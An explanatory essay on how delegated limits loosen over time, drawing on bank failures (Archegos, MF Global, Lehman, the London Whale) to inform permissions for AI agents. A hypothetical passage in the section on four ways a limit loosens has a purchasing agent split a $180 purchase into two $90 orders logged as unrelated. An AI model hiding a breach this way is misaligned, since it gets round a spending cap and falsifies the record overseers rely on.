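# How the authority of AI agents grows step by step, and what trading limits teach about controlling it

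## What is a limit on delegated authority, and in what ways can it loosen?

Delegated authority is permission to act for someone else without asking first. A bank gives it to a trader who buys and sells with the bank's money, and a company gives it to an employee with a purchasing card. People now also give it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing software or ordering goods. Whoever delegates usually writes down, or sets in software, what the trader or agent may do without asking, and this statement is the *mandate*. A *limit* is a number or rule that marks the edge of the mandate, such as a maximum position in one share or a list of permitted actions. *Exposure* is the amount, by a stated measure, the firm could lose on what the trader or agent has taken on. A *breach* is exposure or action beyond the limit in force at the time.

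Limits tend to loosen over time. Several banks and brokers lost very large sums after their staff raised limits, changed how they were measured or ignored them, in small steps. The permissions of AI agents also widen in steps, so the financial record may help the people who set them.

### Why firms limit people they trust

A firm presumably trusts the judgement of a trader it hires, but it still sets a limit, mainly because the trader sees only one desk and the whole firm bears the loss. *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), guidance from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, defines its terms in line with this reasoning. Risk capacity is the most risk a firm can carry with its present resources. Risk appetite is the amount it chooses to carry within that capacity, and risk limits divide the appetite among business lines, legal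 entities and types of risk. Suppose a firm could survive a loss of $100 million, decides to risk $60 million, and gives six desks $10 million each. If a trader asks for $15 million, the extra $5 million must either come from another desk or add to the firm's total risk, and the trader is badly placed to judge whether that is wise.

Limits also help prevent fraud and stop people from exceeding their authority. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), guidelines from the international committee of bank supervisors, calls for checks on the discretion of managers and staff for these reasons. Even at a small bank, more than one person should make the key decisions.

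The same guidelines divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". The first line is the business that takes the risk and earns the revenue. The second line includes an independent risk function, which measures and monitors what the business does. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two. Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, the board of directors approves the overall risk appetite, and the chief risk officer works with the chief executive and the finance chief to turn it into limits for each business. The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk* (2026) adds that someone outside the business should set and verify the limits, that the independent risk function should approve any exception, and that large exceptions should go to senior management. The Basel Committee (2024) finalised its guidelines on counterparty credit risk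 in December 2024, replacing guidance from 1999.

The first step after a breach is *escalation*, which means passing the breach to someone with authority to order a reduction in exposure. Business heads should report it promptly to the chief risk officer, who takes it to the chief executive and the board if it could push the firm past its risk appetite. The Basel Committee also expects banks to have a plan for cutting exposure that works even in volatile markets, and members of the risk committee to be able to order a cut over the objections of the business. A passive breach, caused by a change in market prices, needs the same review as one caused by a trader. A breach caused by bad data still needs a formal exception, small enough that the limit still has some effect while staff fix the data.

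### How a bank measures exposure

All of this depends on a number for the exposure, and there are several ways to produce one. The most common for a trading portfolio is *value at risk*, or VaR. BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, defines it as the worst expected loss from market movements over a given period at a chosen confidence level. Written out, if L is the loss over one day, the one-day 95% VaR is the smallest amount v for which

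P(L > v) ≤ 5%.

If daily returns follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, the formula becomes

VaR = 1.645 × σ × V,

where V is the value of the portfolio and σ the standard deviation of its daily returns. For $10 million of shares with a σ of 2%, the VaR is 1.645 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $329,000. On about one trading day in twenty the loss will be larger, and VaR gives no information about how much larger. A related measure, expected shortfall, averages the losses beyond VaR, and comes to about $413,000 here.

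Both figures rest on an assumption about how markets usually behave. The Basel Committee found that losses in most banks' trading books during the global financial crisis were significantly higher than the minimum capital required by the old market-risk rules, and it made banks add a second VaR calculated on a year of severe losses. Banks also use *stress scenarios*, which calculate the loss from an assumed severe market move, regardless of how likely that move is. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank supervisor, fined two units of Credit Suisse, and its *Final Notice* (2023) describes two of these scenarios. "Severe Equity Crash" assumed that shares in developed markets fell 30% in a month, and "Bad Week Equity Crash" that they fell 20% in a week. On the same $10 million of shares, the first gives a loss of $3 million, about nine times the VaR, and the second a loss of $2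 million. A bank that replaces the first scenario with the second cuts its measured exposure by a third without selling anything.

The Credit Suisse case centered on another kind of exposure, the amount a bank could lose if a client fails to pay. The client was Archegos Capital Management, an American firm that invested private wealth. Under its swaps with the bank, Archegos received any rise in the value of certain shares and paid the bank any fall. The bank bought the shares to offset its own position. Two kinds of collateral protect a bank in such a trade. The client posts *initial margin* at the start, to cover losses between the client's last payment and the bank's sale of the shares. *Variation margin* changes hands as prices move, to settle gains and losses so far.

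A client that enters a swap with a bank on $100 million of shares, with initial margin of 7.5%, posts $7.5 million. If the shares fall to $94 million, the client owes $6 million of variation margin. If the client cannot pay and the bank sells the shares for $90 million, the bank loses $10 million. The initial margin covers $7.5 million of that, leaving a shortfall of $2.5 million. *Potential exposure* is an estimate of how large such a shortfall could become, at a given confidence level, which Credit Suisse set at 95%. The estimate can be far off. The Basel Committee notes that in the Archegos default the forecast was less than a tenth of the losses that followed.

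Margin can also shrink relative to the position when the client does nothing wrong. If the shares in the example double in value, the same $7.5 million covers only 3.75% of the position. Dynamic margining recalculates the requirement as the position changes, but Archegos had static margin on its swaps, so its initial margin stayed the same unless the bank asked for more.

### What an AI agent's mandate consists of

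An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, selects an action, runs it through a software tool, receives the result and selects the next action, until the task is finished or something stops it. The tools might search the web, edit files, send email or pay a supplier. Part of the agent's mandate is usually in words ("order printer paper when we run low"). The rest is configuration, which sets the tools the agent has, the credentials (passwords, access keys, card details) those tools can use, and how much the agent may spend. A *permission prompt* is a request that the user approve one action before it runs. An *allow-rule* is a saved setting that lets the agent carry out a whole class of actions without a prompt. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can save an allow-rule by choosing one of the answers to a permission prompt.

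A written instruction influences what the model attempts, but the model can misread it or follow a conflicting instruction from a web page. A configuration setting that ordinary software enforces, however, does not depend on the model following it. Engineers similarly distinguish between a *hard block*, which stops an action and cannot be overridden by the person or agent taking it, and a *soft warning*, which signals a problem but lets the action go ahead if someone confirms it.

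Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) shows what a carefully built mandate can look like. According to AP2, existing payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, replaces that click in two ways. The user either sees and approves the final basket, or signs a set of constraints in advance and is absent for the purchase. *Agents of Commerce*, which describes an earlier version, mentions constraints on price, timing and the attributes of the item. When the user is absent, the agent assembles a basket within these constraints and signs it with its own key. The merchant checks the basket against the constraints, the provider of the payment credential checks the payment, and both must refuse if anything fails to match. These checks run in deterministic code because AP2 treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.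 AP2 also recommends that the agent's authority expire as soon as the task allows.

That is a hard block with an expiry date, and many agents have no limit that strict. Most of their limits list permitted actions without estimating the possible loss. Even a spending cap measures exposure only roughly, since a $40 order can start a subscription or give card details to a fraudulent seller.

### Four ways a limit loosens

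A small design office might give an agent a company card to buy supplies, with a cap of $100 per purchase, including tax and delivery. The office manager sets the cap, and a bookkeeper reads the card statement every month. The cap can loosen in four ways.

The manager can raise the cap. If the agent proposes a $130 printer part, for example, the manager may review the request and change the cap to $150. Somebody with authority made the change, and it is on record. A *temporary increase* raises the limit until a stated date, for example during an office move. On that date the cap returns to its earlier level unless someone extends the increase. Credit Suisse approved a stress limit of US$900 million for Archegos until the end of November 2020. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that the bank then extended it to the end of December, the morning after the request. MF Global, a futures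 broker, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers also approved looser limits before they failed.

In *re-measurement*, the cap stays at $100 but the manager changes what counts towards it. If tax and delivery no longer count, a $98 item fits under the cap even if the total comes to $121. Anyone who checks only the cap will miss the change. Credit Suisse did something similar when it approved measuring Archegos, for a time, against the milder "Bad Week" scenario.

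An order for $112 may also go through because the card company applies no cap of its own, and the bookkeeper notices but does nothing. Next month there are three such orders. The limit in the mandate is still $100, but the working limit is now whatever amount would make the bookkeeper object. By the start of March 2021, Archegos had been above its potential-exposure limit for more than 170 business days. Staff received regular emails about the excess but generally discounted it because they suspected that a new model was overstating the exposure. The bank did not confirm that the model was accurate until February 2021.

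In the remaining case, the breach is hidden. The agent needs a $180 set of items, splits the purchase into two $90 orders, and logs them as unrelated. The manager and the bookkeeper see two orders under the cap. Whether or not the software was trying to deceive them, the record is false, so they cannot respond to the breach. The financial counterpart is the rogue trader who books fictitious trades.

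Small changes in the facts can move the split order from one of these categories to another. If the log openly shows that both orders belong to one purchase, and the bookkeeper lets them pass, the office has tolerated a breach. If the manager then rewrites the cap to apply to each order, that is re-measurement. If the cap applied to each order from the start, there was no breach, but the measure was badly chosen. Sorting a case requires knowing what the limit applied to at the time, whether the record was true, and whether someone with authority made a decision.

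*Limit drift* is the gradual loosening of a limit through approved increases, exceptions, changed measures or tolerated breaches. The term excludes hidden breaches, because the overseers have not changed what they allow and would probably object if they knew.

### When an increase is justified

Many increases are sensible. An office that keeps a $100 cap for ten years will end up approving nearly everything by hand. The Financial Stability Board wants limits to adapt when a business has a good opportunity, as long as the firm stays within its total risk appetite. To do that, the firm can add capacity, cut risk elsewhere or transfer another desk's unused limit. The Basel Committee asks banks to recalibrate limits after significant changes in markets, strategy or measurement methods, and warns against limits so low that they no longer credibly reflect how much risk the bank will tolerate.

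An increase is justified, rather than drift, when it rests on new evidence about the larger amount. Suppose the agent has made 200 purchases under $100 without an error, and the manager considers raising the cap to $400. If errors are independent and equally likely on each purchase, the clean record supports, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1.5%. But that record is evidence about buying printer paper and toner. At $400 the agent would be choosing monitors and chairs from other sellers with different return terms, and a dishonest seller would gain more by misleading it.

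To learn about purchases above the $100 cap, the manager could let the agent propose them for two months while a person approves each one, count how often that person would have chosen differently, and estimate what the office would lose in a bad month. The results might support raising the cap to $400, raising it to $200, or leaving it unchanged. Trouble-free purchases at $95 are also some evidence about purchases at $105, but the same argument works equally well at every later step, which is how the cap drifts upward. Four increases of 20% take it from $100 to $207 without anyone having asked whether $207 is reasonable.

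A limit can be raised even when the evidence favors lowering it. In January 2021, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Credit Suisse's second-line credit team lowered its internal rating of Archegos from BB- to B+. At the same time, it proposed raising the client's potential-exposure limit from US$20 million to US$50 million, although the existing limit was already double the recommended amount for a B+ client. Senior risk managers described the facts as unusual, held a brief call and approved the increase in early February. Archegos defaulted on 26 March, and Credit Suisse lost about US$5.5 billion.

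## How does a limit grow when every increase is approved?

Credit Suisse raised its limit for Archegos after one brief call. At the futures broker MF Global, the board raised the limit on European government bonds four times in nine months during the euro debt crisis, each time in response to a formal request. The limit was $4 billion in September 2010 and $8.5 billion in June 2011, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Staff Report* (2012). MF Global filed for bankruptcy on 31 October 2011, with a $1.6 billion shortfall in its customers' funds.

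### What MF Global was buying

MF Global was losing money when Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs, became chief executive in March 2010. He planned to turn the broker into an investment bank and needed earnings during the change. Short-dated bonds of Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain seemed a good source. They were cheap because investors feared a default, but European governments had set up a bailout fund in May 2010, and Corzine expected it to protect bondholders until these bonds matured.

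The firm bought the bonds and pledged them as collateral for loans that ran until the bonds matured, which is known as a *repurchase-to-maturity* trade. The bonds paid more interest than the loans cost. Accounting rules treated the trade as a sale, so MF Global could book the profit at once and remove the bonds from its balance sheet. But it still bore the loss if a government defaulted, and it had to post more margin if the bonds lost value or if LCH.Clearnet, the clearing house behind the financing, raised its requirements.

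LCH.Clearnet at first asked for margin of as little as 3%, or $120 million on $4 billion of bonds and $255 million on $8.5 billion. In November 2010 it demanded 15% on some Irish bonds. At that rate, an $8.5 billion portfolio would have required $1.275 billion, most of MF Global's equity, which was roughly $1.6 billion in August 2011. The firm could therefore run out of cash even if every government paid its debts in full.

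### Four approved increases

The growth began before the board was involved. MF Global had appointed Michael Roseman chief risk officer in August 2008, after a trader's unauthorized bets on wheat cost the firm $141.5 million. Roseman testified in *Statement of Michael K. Roseman* (2012) that positions in the weaker European countries were under $500 million in March 2010. That summer he and Corzine agreed on a limit of $1 billion, with maturities of up to 12 months. By mid-September, positions and limits had reached $1.5 billion to $2 billion. Until then the two men had managed the limits under authority the board had delegated, but Roseman now told Corzine that the sums were large enough that the board should decide.

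The board's first limit, $4 billion, was at least double the existing one and four times what the two men had agreed in the summer. In proportion, this was the largest step of all. The later ones look modest beside it:

| Decision | New limit | Increase over previous limit | Increase since September 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | $4.0 billion | | |
| 8 November 2010 | $4.75 billion | 19% | 19% |
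| Early March 2011 | $5.8 billion, until 31 March | 22% | 45% |
| 23 March 2011 | $6.8 billion, until 30 September | 17% | 70% |
| Early June 2011 | $8.5 billion | 25% | 112.5% |

The four percentage increases add up to 83%, but they more than doubled the limit because each built on the one before. The $6.8 billion is $5.8 billion for Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain plus $1 billion for Belgium. The staff's wording is ambiguous, and the $5.8 billion may already include Belgium, which would make the June increase 47%. The larger total is more likely, because MF Global's annual report that May gave a net position of $6.3 billion.

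At the September meeting the directors heard about the strategy and its risks, and Corzine pressed for $4 billion. Roseman had already told Corzine that he was worried about how much capital the firm could lose and, increasingly, about *liquidity*, the firm's ability to raise cash when lenders demanded it. In the same month Corzine hired a search firm to look for a new chief risk officer.

By late October the positions had nearly filled the new limit, and management asked Roseman to request a limit of $4.75 billion. When he showed his stress scenarios to Corzine and others, he was told they were implausible. He presented them to the board anyway, estimating how much cash the firm would need if bond prices fell and lenders raised their margin requirements, first country by country and then for all countries and lenders at once. Some directors doubted that everything could go wrong together.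 The board approved the increase on condition that it review the limits in early 2011.

Roseman was gone before that review. In November Corzine told him that he would report to the chief operating officer, Bradley Abelow, rather than directly to the board. Abelow had been Corzine's chief of staff in New Jersey. In January 2011 Corzine dismissed Roseman and appointed Michael Stockman, who also reported to Abelow. Corzine had taken personal responsibility for the bond trades and sometimes told staff when to enter or leave a position, so he had chosen the officer who advised the board on the limit for his own trades.

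Most of the evidence that emerged between November and March supported a lower limit. The higher margin on Irish bonds had forced MF Global to meet a margin call, a small version of what Roseman's scenarios described. Standard & Poor's had cut the firm's credit rating to one notch above junk. In December the firm's auditors warned Corzine that changes in the value of the trades could show up in the firm's profits. Corzine complained that he would not have entered the trades if he had understood this.

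The limit still went up. In late February a director, Martin Glynn, had warned Stockman to expect "tremendous pressure" to approve higher limits to make up for weak earnings elsewhere. A few days later Stockman supported an increase to $5.8 billion. In his memo to the board, he presented the trade as a "unique opportunity" and set aside the risk of default because market prices implied a very small chance of it. He also estimated that margin calls and higher margin requirements could take between $297 million and $761 million in cash, so the directors had been told about the liquidity risk.

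### A temporary increase that never ended

The early March increase was temporary. The limit was due to fall on 31 March, but only to $5 billion rather than the earlier $4.75 billion, so part of the increase was permanent from the start. On 23 March the board's executive committee extended the higher limit by six months. In June, with more than three months of the extension left, the board replaced that limit with one of $8.5 billion, so the $5 billion limit never took effect.

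An expiry date on a limit increase could do little at MF Global, because the trades outlasted it. The firm meant to hold the bonds until they matured, in some cases as late as December 2012. The position had grown to $5.8 billion in March, and it could return to $5 billion by the end of the month only if enough bonds happened to mature or the firm sold or hedged some of them. Without a plan to reduce the position, the expiry date only determined when management would have to ask again.

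The extension also made the next request look smaller. The $8.4 billion that Corzine asked for in June would have been a 68% increase from $5 billion, but it was only a 24% increase from $6.8 billion, much like the increases the board had already accepted. Psychology may partly explain why the directors were willing to agree, but they were also comparing each request with a limit they had just moved.

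In June the directors did hesitate. MF Global had recently reported an annual loss of $81.2 million, and they asked to meet without management. Outside the room, Corzine said that if they did not think he was the right person, maybe they should find someone else. The directors discussed their concern about the exposure and then approved a limit of $8.5 billion, slightly more than he had requested.

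This time, Stockman's support depended on the chief financial officer ensuring that the firm had enough cash for the stress scenarios. That same month, MF Global's internal auditors found that the firm had never established a formal framework for managing liquidity and that its stress testing was inadequate. The firm was therefore poorly equipped to tell whether it met Stockman's condition.

By July Stockman was giving much the same advice as his predecessor. He recommended hedging part of the position and preparing a plan to reduce it, and on 30 July he wrote to Corzine that he did not support any further increase. At the board meeting of 11 August, with the net position at $7.4 billion, Stockman said the firm might need as much as $930 million in extra funding, more than half its equity. Corzine again invited the directors to replace him if they had lost confidence in him, this time in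 person. Stockman heard about this invitation only from a colleague.

The board finally capped the portfolio, but it rejected hedging as too expensive and decided to let the position shrink as bonds matured. These decisions stopped new purchases but left MF Global exposed for months to margin calls on the bonds it already held. A contingency plan that reached the directors in mid-October, about two weeks before the firm failed, estimated that it had enough cash for one month of severe stress.

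*MF Global Summary and Analysis* (2013), by the American advocacy group Cause of Action, says Corzine was right that the governments would not default, and points instead to the margin calls. So of Roseman's two worries, the one about liquidity, which directors had found hard to believe, proved correct.

### Where the trustees' figures differ

Louis Freeh, the bankruptcy trustee for MF Global's parent company, reported faster growth. According to Treasury & Risk (2013), he found that Corzine had built the position from $400 million in mid-September 2010 to $8.3 billion by the end of the following August, about 21 times as much. The House Financial Services Committee's staff put it at $1.5 billion to $2 billion at the start of that period and $7.4 billion in August. A statement on PR Newswire from James Giddens, the trustee for the American brokerage subsidiary, gives a peak of nearly $7 billion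 in October.

The figures differ partly because Freeh measured the position, while the rise from $4 billion to $8.5 billion was in the limit, which was well above the position at first. For August, the staff's figure is net of offsetting trades, and Freeh's is probably gross. The starting figures are harder to reconcile. Roseman recalled that in mid-September the firm was still evaluating a large expansion through repurchase-to-maturity trades, so Freeh may have counted only those trades. The staff's starting figure is based on Roseman's memory.

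Their account has other weaknesses. Much of its detail about the meetings came from Roseman and Stockman, who both had reputations to protect. The staff worked for the Republican majority, and Corzine had held office as a Democrat. But minutes and memos also document the November and March decisions.

Freeh said that "negligent conduct" contributed to the failure, according to Fox Business' *Trustee Pins MF Global Collapse on Corzine Strategy*, although he accepted that a slow economic recovery had played a role. Corzine's spokesman dismissed Freeh's report as hindsight. He said Corzine had taken over a money-losing business and begun to improve it with board oversight, as quoted in The Forward's *Jon Corzine Slammed in Report on Collapse of MF Global*. Stockman denied the charge in the headline *Former MF Global CRO Stockman a 'yes man', Congress charges*, and his advice in July 2011 supports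 his denial.

The spokesman was right about the oversight. The directors voted on every increase from September 2010, and by November they had seen estimates of how the trade could drain the firm's cash. Roseman told Congress that the trouble lay in how the firm governed concentrated positions, its resistance to certain stress scenarios, and a shortage of capital and cash for the strategy, rather than in a lack of transparency about the risks.

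### Lehman Brothers: the limit follows the position

MF Global's directors generally voted before the position outgrew the limit. At Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, the position often grew first. Valukas (2010) reconstructed the bank's decisions for the bankruptcy court in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*.

Until 2006 Lehman acquired mortgages and loans mainly to sell them, which its staff called the "moving" business. That year it began to shift to the "storage" business, in which it kept them. It put its own money into commercial property, private equity and loans for corporate takeovers, all of which are hard to sell in a falling market. Lehman held about $700 billion of assets on about $25 billion of capital, and it relied on lenders who could refuse to renew their loans from one day to the next.

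Lehman's central control was its *risk appetite* limit. Each day the bank combined market risk, credit risk and the risk of sudden events into one figure, based on how much it could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. For 2007 management raised the firm-wide limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion, or 43%. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had argued for $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion, an increase of 13% or 17%. The final figure was apparently a compromise between her and other senior managers.

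To justify it, Lehman changed the way it calculated the limit. Under the 2006 method, the 2007 limit would have been several hundred million dollars lower. Anyone who saw only the new number would have taken it for the result of a formula, when managers had in fact negotiated it. (JPMorgan later made room for more risk from the other side, by recalculating its exposure.)

Lehman used up the $3.3 billion within a few months. In May 2007 it committed to taking over Archstone, a real estate investment trust. Its share of the deal included $2.3 billion of *bridge equity*, an ownership stake that a bank takes on hoping to resell it quickly. Lehman left this stake out of its risk figure until August. Valukas found that if Lehman had included it promptly, managers would have seen at once that the firm was over its limit.

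Lehman exceeded the limit by an average of $62 million in August 2007 and $608 million in September. It raised the limit again rather than cutting its positions aggressively. Two further increases brought the limit to $4 billion by December, 74% higher than a year earlier. In January 2008 Lehman was still over it, by an average of $708 million.

Antoncic was no longer in charge of risk by the end of this period. According to press reports that Valukas cites, Lehman removed her in 2007 because she opposed its growing holdings of risky and illiquid investments.

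### A limit that Lehman stopped enforcing

Lehman also had a limit on single transactions, which it had agreed with the credit rating agencies. One part capped the size of a takeover loan, and the other capped the amount Lehman could expect to lose on it. The executive committee could waive the limit, but Lehman told outsiders it would do so only in "rare circumstances".

In late 2006 management decided not to enforce the limit, because Lehman was losing deals because of it. The limit depended partly on a bank's equity, and Lehman had much less than the commercial banks it competed with. By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded the $250 million loss threshold, some by a factor of six. On 24 of the largest deals, it had promised roughly $10 billion more than the limit would have allowed.

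Management then considered raising the loss threshold to $400 million. Only nine of the deals would have exceeded it, so the change would have removed about 20 breaches from the record without making any of the loans safer.

The people who ran these businesses could no longer tell which limits they had to follow. In April 2007 Kentaro Umezaki, head of strategy for the fixed-income division, complained in an email that the chief executive, Richard Fuld, was encouraging growth while Lehman was close to its risk limits. Umezaki also asked whether the firm had a limit on takeover lending, which colleagues had debated for years. Lehman eventually exceeded its concentration limit for takeover loans by 100% and its limit for commercial property by 70%.

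### What the stress tests left out

Lehman ran monthly stress tests with 13 or 14 scenarios, such as the stock market crash of 1987. It had designed them for assets that trade freely, at a time when it owned little else. As it moved into commercial property and private equity, it continued to leave those investments out. Until late 2007 it also left out takeover loans that it had promised but not yet paid, apparently by mistake. In 2008 its risk staff experimented with tests that covered the missing property and private equity investments:

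| Experimental test | Loss on assets in the regular tests | Loss on assets left out | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2.0 billion | $7.4 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Second | $2.5 billion | $10.9 billion | $13.4 billion |

The regular tests would have caught only about a fifth of the loss in either case. The second loss was more than half of Lehman's capital. By then the bank had long owned the assets, and the risk staff never shared these results with senior management.

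The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised Lehman and required it to run stress tests, knew that the tests excluded these investments. Lehman did not take significant steps to include its private equity positions until 2008. According to the SEC's notes of a meeting in July 2007, a Lehman risk manager called the risk appetite limit a "true, hard limit", whereas he compared value at risk to a speed bump. Antoncic then came in and told the officials much the same. Lehman exceeded the limit by an average of $41 million that month, which was the first of eight consecutive months above it.

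However, Lehman had set the limit itself, and exceeding it did not in itself break the law. The SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did not place monitors inside the firm until March 2008, after its rival Bear Stearns nearly collapsed, and those monitors focused on liquidity.

### The case for Lehman's managers

Valukas found no *colorable claims*, or claims plausible enough to bring to court, against Lehman's officers or directors over these investment decisions. Delaware law, which governed the company, protects business judgments unless the decision-makers acted recklessly or irrationally. Lehman's managers had reasons to expect a profit. Other banks were earning well from similar investments, and Lehman had gained ground in earlier downturns by expanding while its competitors retreated. For 2007 it reported record earnings of more than $4 billion. Separately from the question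 of risk, Valukas did find grounds for claims over Lehman's accounts, from which the company had temporarily removed about $50 billion of assets at the end of two quarters in 2008.

He also accepted that the limits existed to make managers consider whether an investment was worth the risk, and that managers were free to decide that it was. This is a good answer to a lawsuit but a poor defense of the limit, because managers expect a profit from nearly every investment they make. If that expectation is enough to override the limit, the limit will almost never stop them. Lehman had also described the limit differently to the SEC.

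The directors had agreed to the strategy in 2006. Management told them more than once that the firm was taking more risk and had gone over its firm-wide limit. Management did not tell them certain details of how far over that limit the firm was or for how long, that it had chosen to exceed some of the concentration limits, or what the stress tests left out. Most of the directors told Valukas that they would have wanted to hear about such problems if they were large and lasting, but would not necessarily have acted on them.

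## How can risk grow under a limit by changing the measure?

Lehman changed its calculation to justify a higher limit. A bank can also keep its limit and change how it measures risk. The best-documented case is the "London Whale", a set of trades that cost JPMorgan Chase at least $6.2 billion in 2012. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the case from internal emails, risk reports and interviews.

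A task force of the bank's own managers also investigated. Its report is more useful for understanding the technical failures than for judging who was to blame. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force's view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched the conclusions Dimon had already reached about himself.

### A hedge that tripled in three months

The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2006 the bank approved a small new portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies seem likely to repay their debts. A *short* position gains when companies get into trouble, while a *long* position earns a regular premium but loses money when they do. The portfolio was supposed to be short overall, to offset some of the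 bank's losses on loans and bonds in a recession.

The portfolio's net size grew more than twelvefold during 2011, from $4 billion to $51 billion. These figures are *notional* amounts, meaning the debt that the contracts refer to, and the bank could lose only part of them. In late 2011 one bet on corporate defaults earned roughly $400 million, which probably made the bank less willing to shrink the portfolio.

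Then management asked the CIO to reduce its *risk-weighted assets*, the figure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. The simplest way was to close positions, but the traders estimated that this would cost about $500 million. Instead, they kept the short positions and bought long ones to offset them. The long positions earned premiums that helped pay for the short ones, but the two did not match well, and the traders kept buying more. By the end of March 2012, the portfolio had a net long position of $157 billion, so it would lose money in the recession it was meant to protect against.

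### January 2012

The CIO had a value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. Both used one-day VaR at 95% confidence. In mid-January the growing derivatives portfolio pushed both the CIO and the bank over their limits, and the bank's breach lasted at least four trading days.

On 23 January Dimon and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, raised the firm-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The emails about the breach also mentioned a remedy, a new VaR model that the CIO had developed. On the positions of 18 January, it would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, to $57 million.

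Those two figures imply an old reading of about $102 million on 18 January. By 27 January the old model gave $132 million, so measured risk had gone up by almost 30% in nine days, while senior managers were receiving notices about the breach. The bank approved the new model on 30 January and applied it to the reading for the 27th:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| CIO's VaR, 27 January 2012 | $132 million | $66 million |
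| Compared with the $95 million limit | 39% over | 31% under |
| CIO's average VaR, first quarter of 2012 | $129 million | $67 million |

JPMorgan's temporary increase expired the next day. MF Global's board had to extend a temporary limit because the firm still held the position. JPMorgan also still held its position, but it no longer needed the higher limit.

That same day, 30 January, the trader who ran the portfolio, Bruno Iksil, described its growing size to his superior as "scary".

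### What a lower reading allows

If a new model gives a fraction k of the old model's reading, a limit of L under the new model allows as much risk as a limit of L/k under the old one. Here k was one half and L was $95 million, so changing the model had the same effect as raising the CIO's limit to $190 million. Instead of having to cut its positions by more than a quarter, the CIO could expand them by 44%, assuming it kept the same mix.

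That January, the chief executive had to approve a 12% increase in the firm-wide limit for about a week, while a technical group that reviewed models had to approve a change equivalent to doubling the CIO's limit with no end date. The group's job was to decide whether the model was sound. Nobody seems to have asked it, or anyone else, whether the CIO should be allowed to take twice the risk.

The model was flawed. The task force found that it ran on Excel spreadsheets into which someone had to copy data by hand, and that one spreadsheet had an error in its formula for how much prices had moved. The modeler had meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a credit spread (the extra interest that investors demand for the risk of default) goes from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives 10/105, or 9.5%. The spreadsheet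 gave 10/210, or 4.8%.

Since VaR is proportional to volatility, an error like this in every instrument would by itself halve the VaR. The task force thought the error probably lowered the VaR but could not tell by how much, because it was unclear which instruments were affected. Some of the derivatives also traded so rarely that their recorded price stayed the same for days, so the model calculated low volatility for them, which also tended to lower the VaR.

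### More than 330 breaches

The CIO tracked several measures besides VaR. Some estimated the effect of wider credit spreads or a market crisis, and *stop-loss advisories* flagged large losses over a set number of days. The CIO broke its limits and advisories more than 330 times from January to April 2012, compared with only a handful of times in the second half of 2011. The total presumably counts a limit again on each day it stayed broken, so it overstates the number of separate problems, but each of those days was still a chance for someone to act.

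The clearest signal came from a measure that the CIO had not changed. It showed how much the CIO would gain or lose if credit spreads moved by a hundredth of a percentage point, and its limit was $5 million. The CIO was about 100% over this limit in January, 270% over in early February and 1,074% over in mid-April, when its exposure was nearly $59 million and the breach had lasted 71 days. Over the same months, under the new VaR model, the CIO was on average comfortably within its VaR limit.

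Staff had an explanation for each breach, and some of the explanations were reasonable on their own, but none led to a smaller position. Staff thought the old VaR model overstated the risk. They considered the credit-spread limit outdated and its measure crude, since it added up sensitivities to different kinds of debt as if all spreads moved together. They also saw little point in enforcing the old limits when new ones were on the way.

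In early March, another measure showed a much worse picture. Regulators had recently begun to require banks to estimate an extreme one-year loss on portfolios of this kind, and the estimate for the CIO's derivatives was $6.3 billion. Peter Weiland, the CIO's senior market risk manager, wrote that the numbers "look like garbage". The eventual loss was within about $100 million of the estimate. The match was partly luck, because the measure is an estimate for a very unlikely year, not a forecast of the actual one. Still, a risk manager should find out why a number like this is so high before deciding that it is wrong.

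The CIO also had no *concentration limits*, which might have helped most. JPMorgan's investment bank used them to cap how much its traders could hold in particular credit indices. The CIO's limits covered the whole office rather than the derivatives portfolio. A cap on each index would have been hard to loosen by changing the measure, because it depends on counting contracts rather than on a model of how prices behave. It would also have limited the danger that VaR handles worst, which is that a trader who owns a large part of a market can't sell without moving the price.

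### How the losses came out

The traders also changed how they measured the value of their positions. Dealers quote a range of prices for these derivatives, and the CIO had normally used the midpoint. According to the subcommittee, the traders began in late January to pick prices nearer the favorable end of the range. By mid-March one of them was keeping a spreadsheet of the difference from the midpoint values, which had reached $432 million. The bank later reduced its first-quarter pre-tax income by $660 million to correct the valuations. American prosecutors charged two of the CIO's staff with hiding losses, but dropped the case in 2017.

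Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, ordered the traders to stop on 23 March, after they had added about $40 billion of long positions that month. Two weeks later Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a JPMorgan trader in London had taken positions large enough to distort prices. Hedge funds on the other side now knew that the bank would have to sell eventually, and the market moved against the bank. On 10 April the CIO reported a loss of $6 million for the day, then an hour and a half later revised it to about $400 million. The revised loss was six times the average VaR under the new model and three times the average under the old one.

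On 13 April Dimon called the press coverage a "tempest in a teapot". That day the bank published an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the CIO, without mentioning that the model had changed. On 10 May it withdrew the model, restated the average as $129 million and announced a loss of more than $2 billion. The loss for the year had reached $5.8 billion by July, when JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the CIO's judgment, execution and escalation in the first quarter "poor". The bank also conceded that scrutiny had not kept up as the portfolio became more complex. By the end of the year the loss was at least $6.2 billion.

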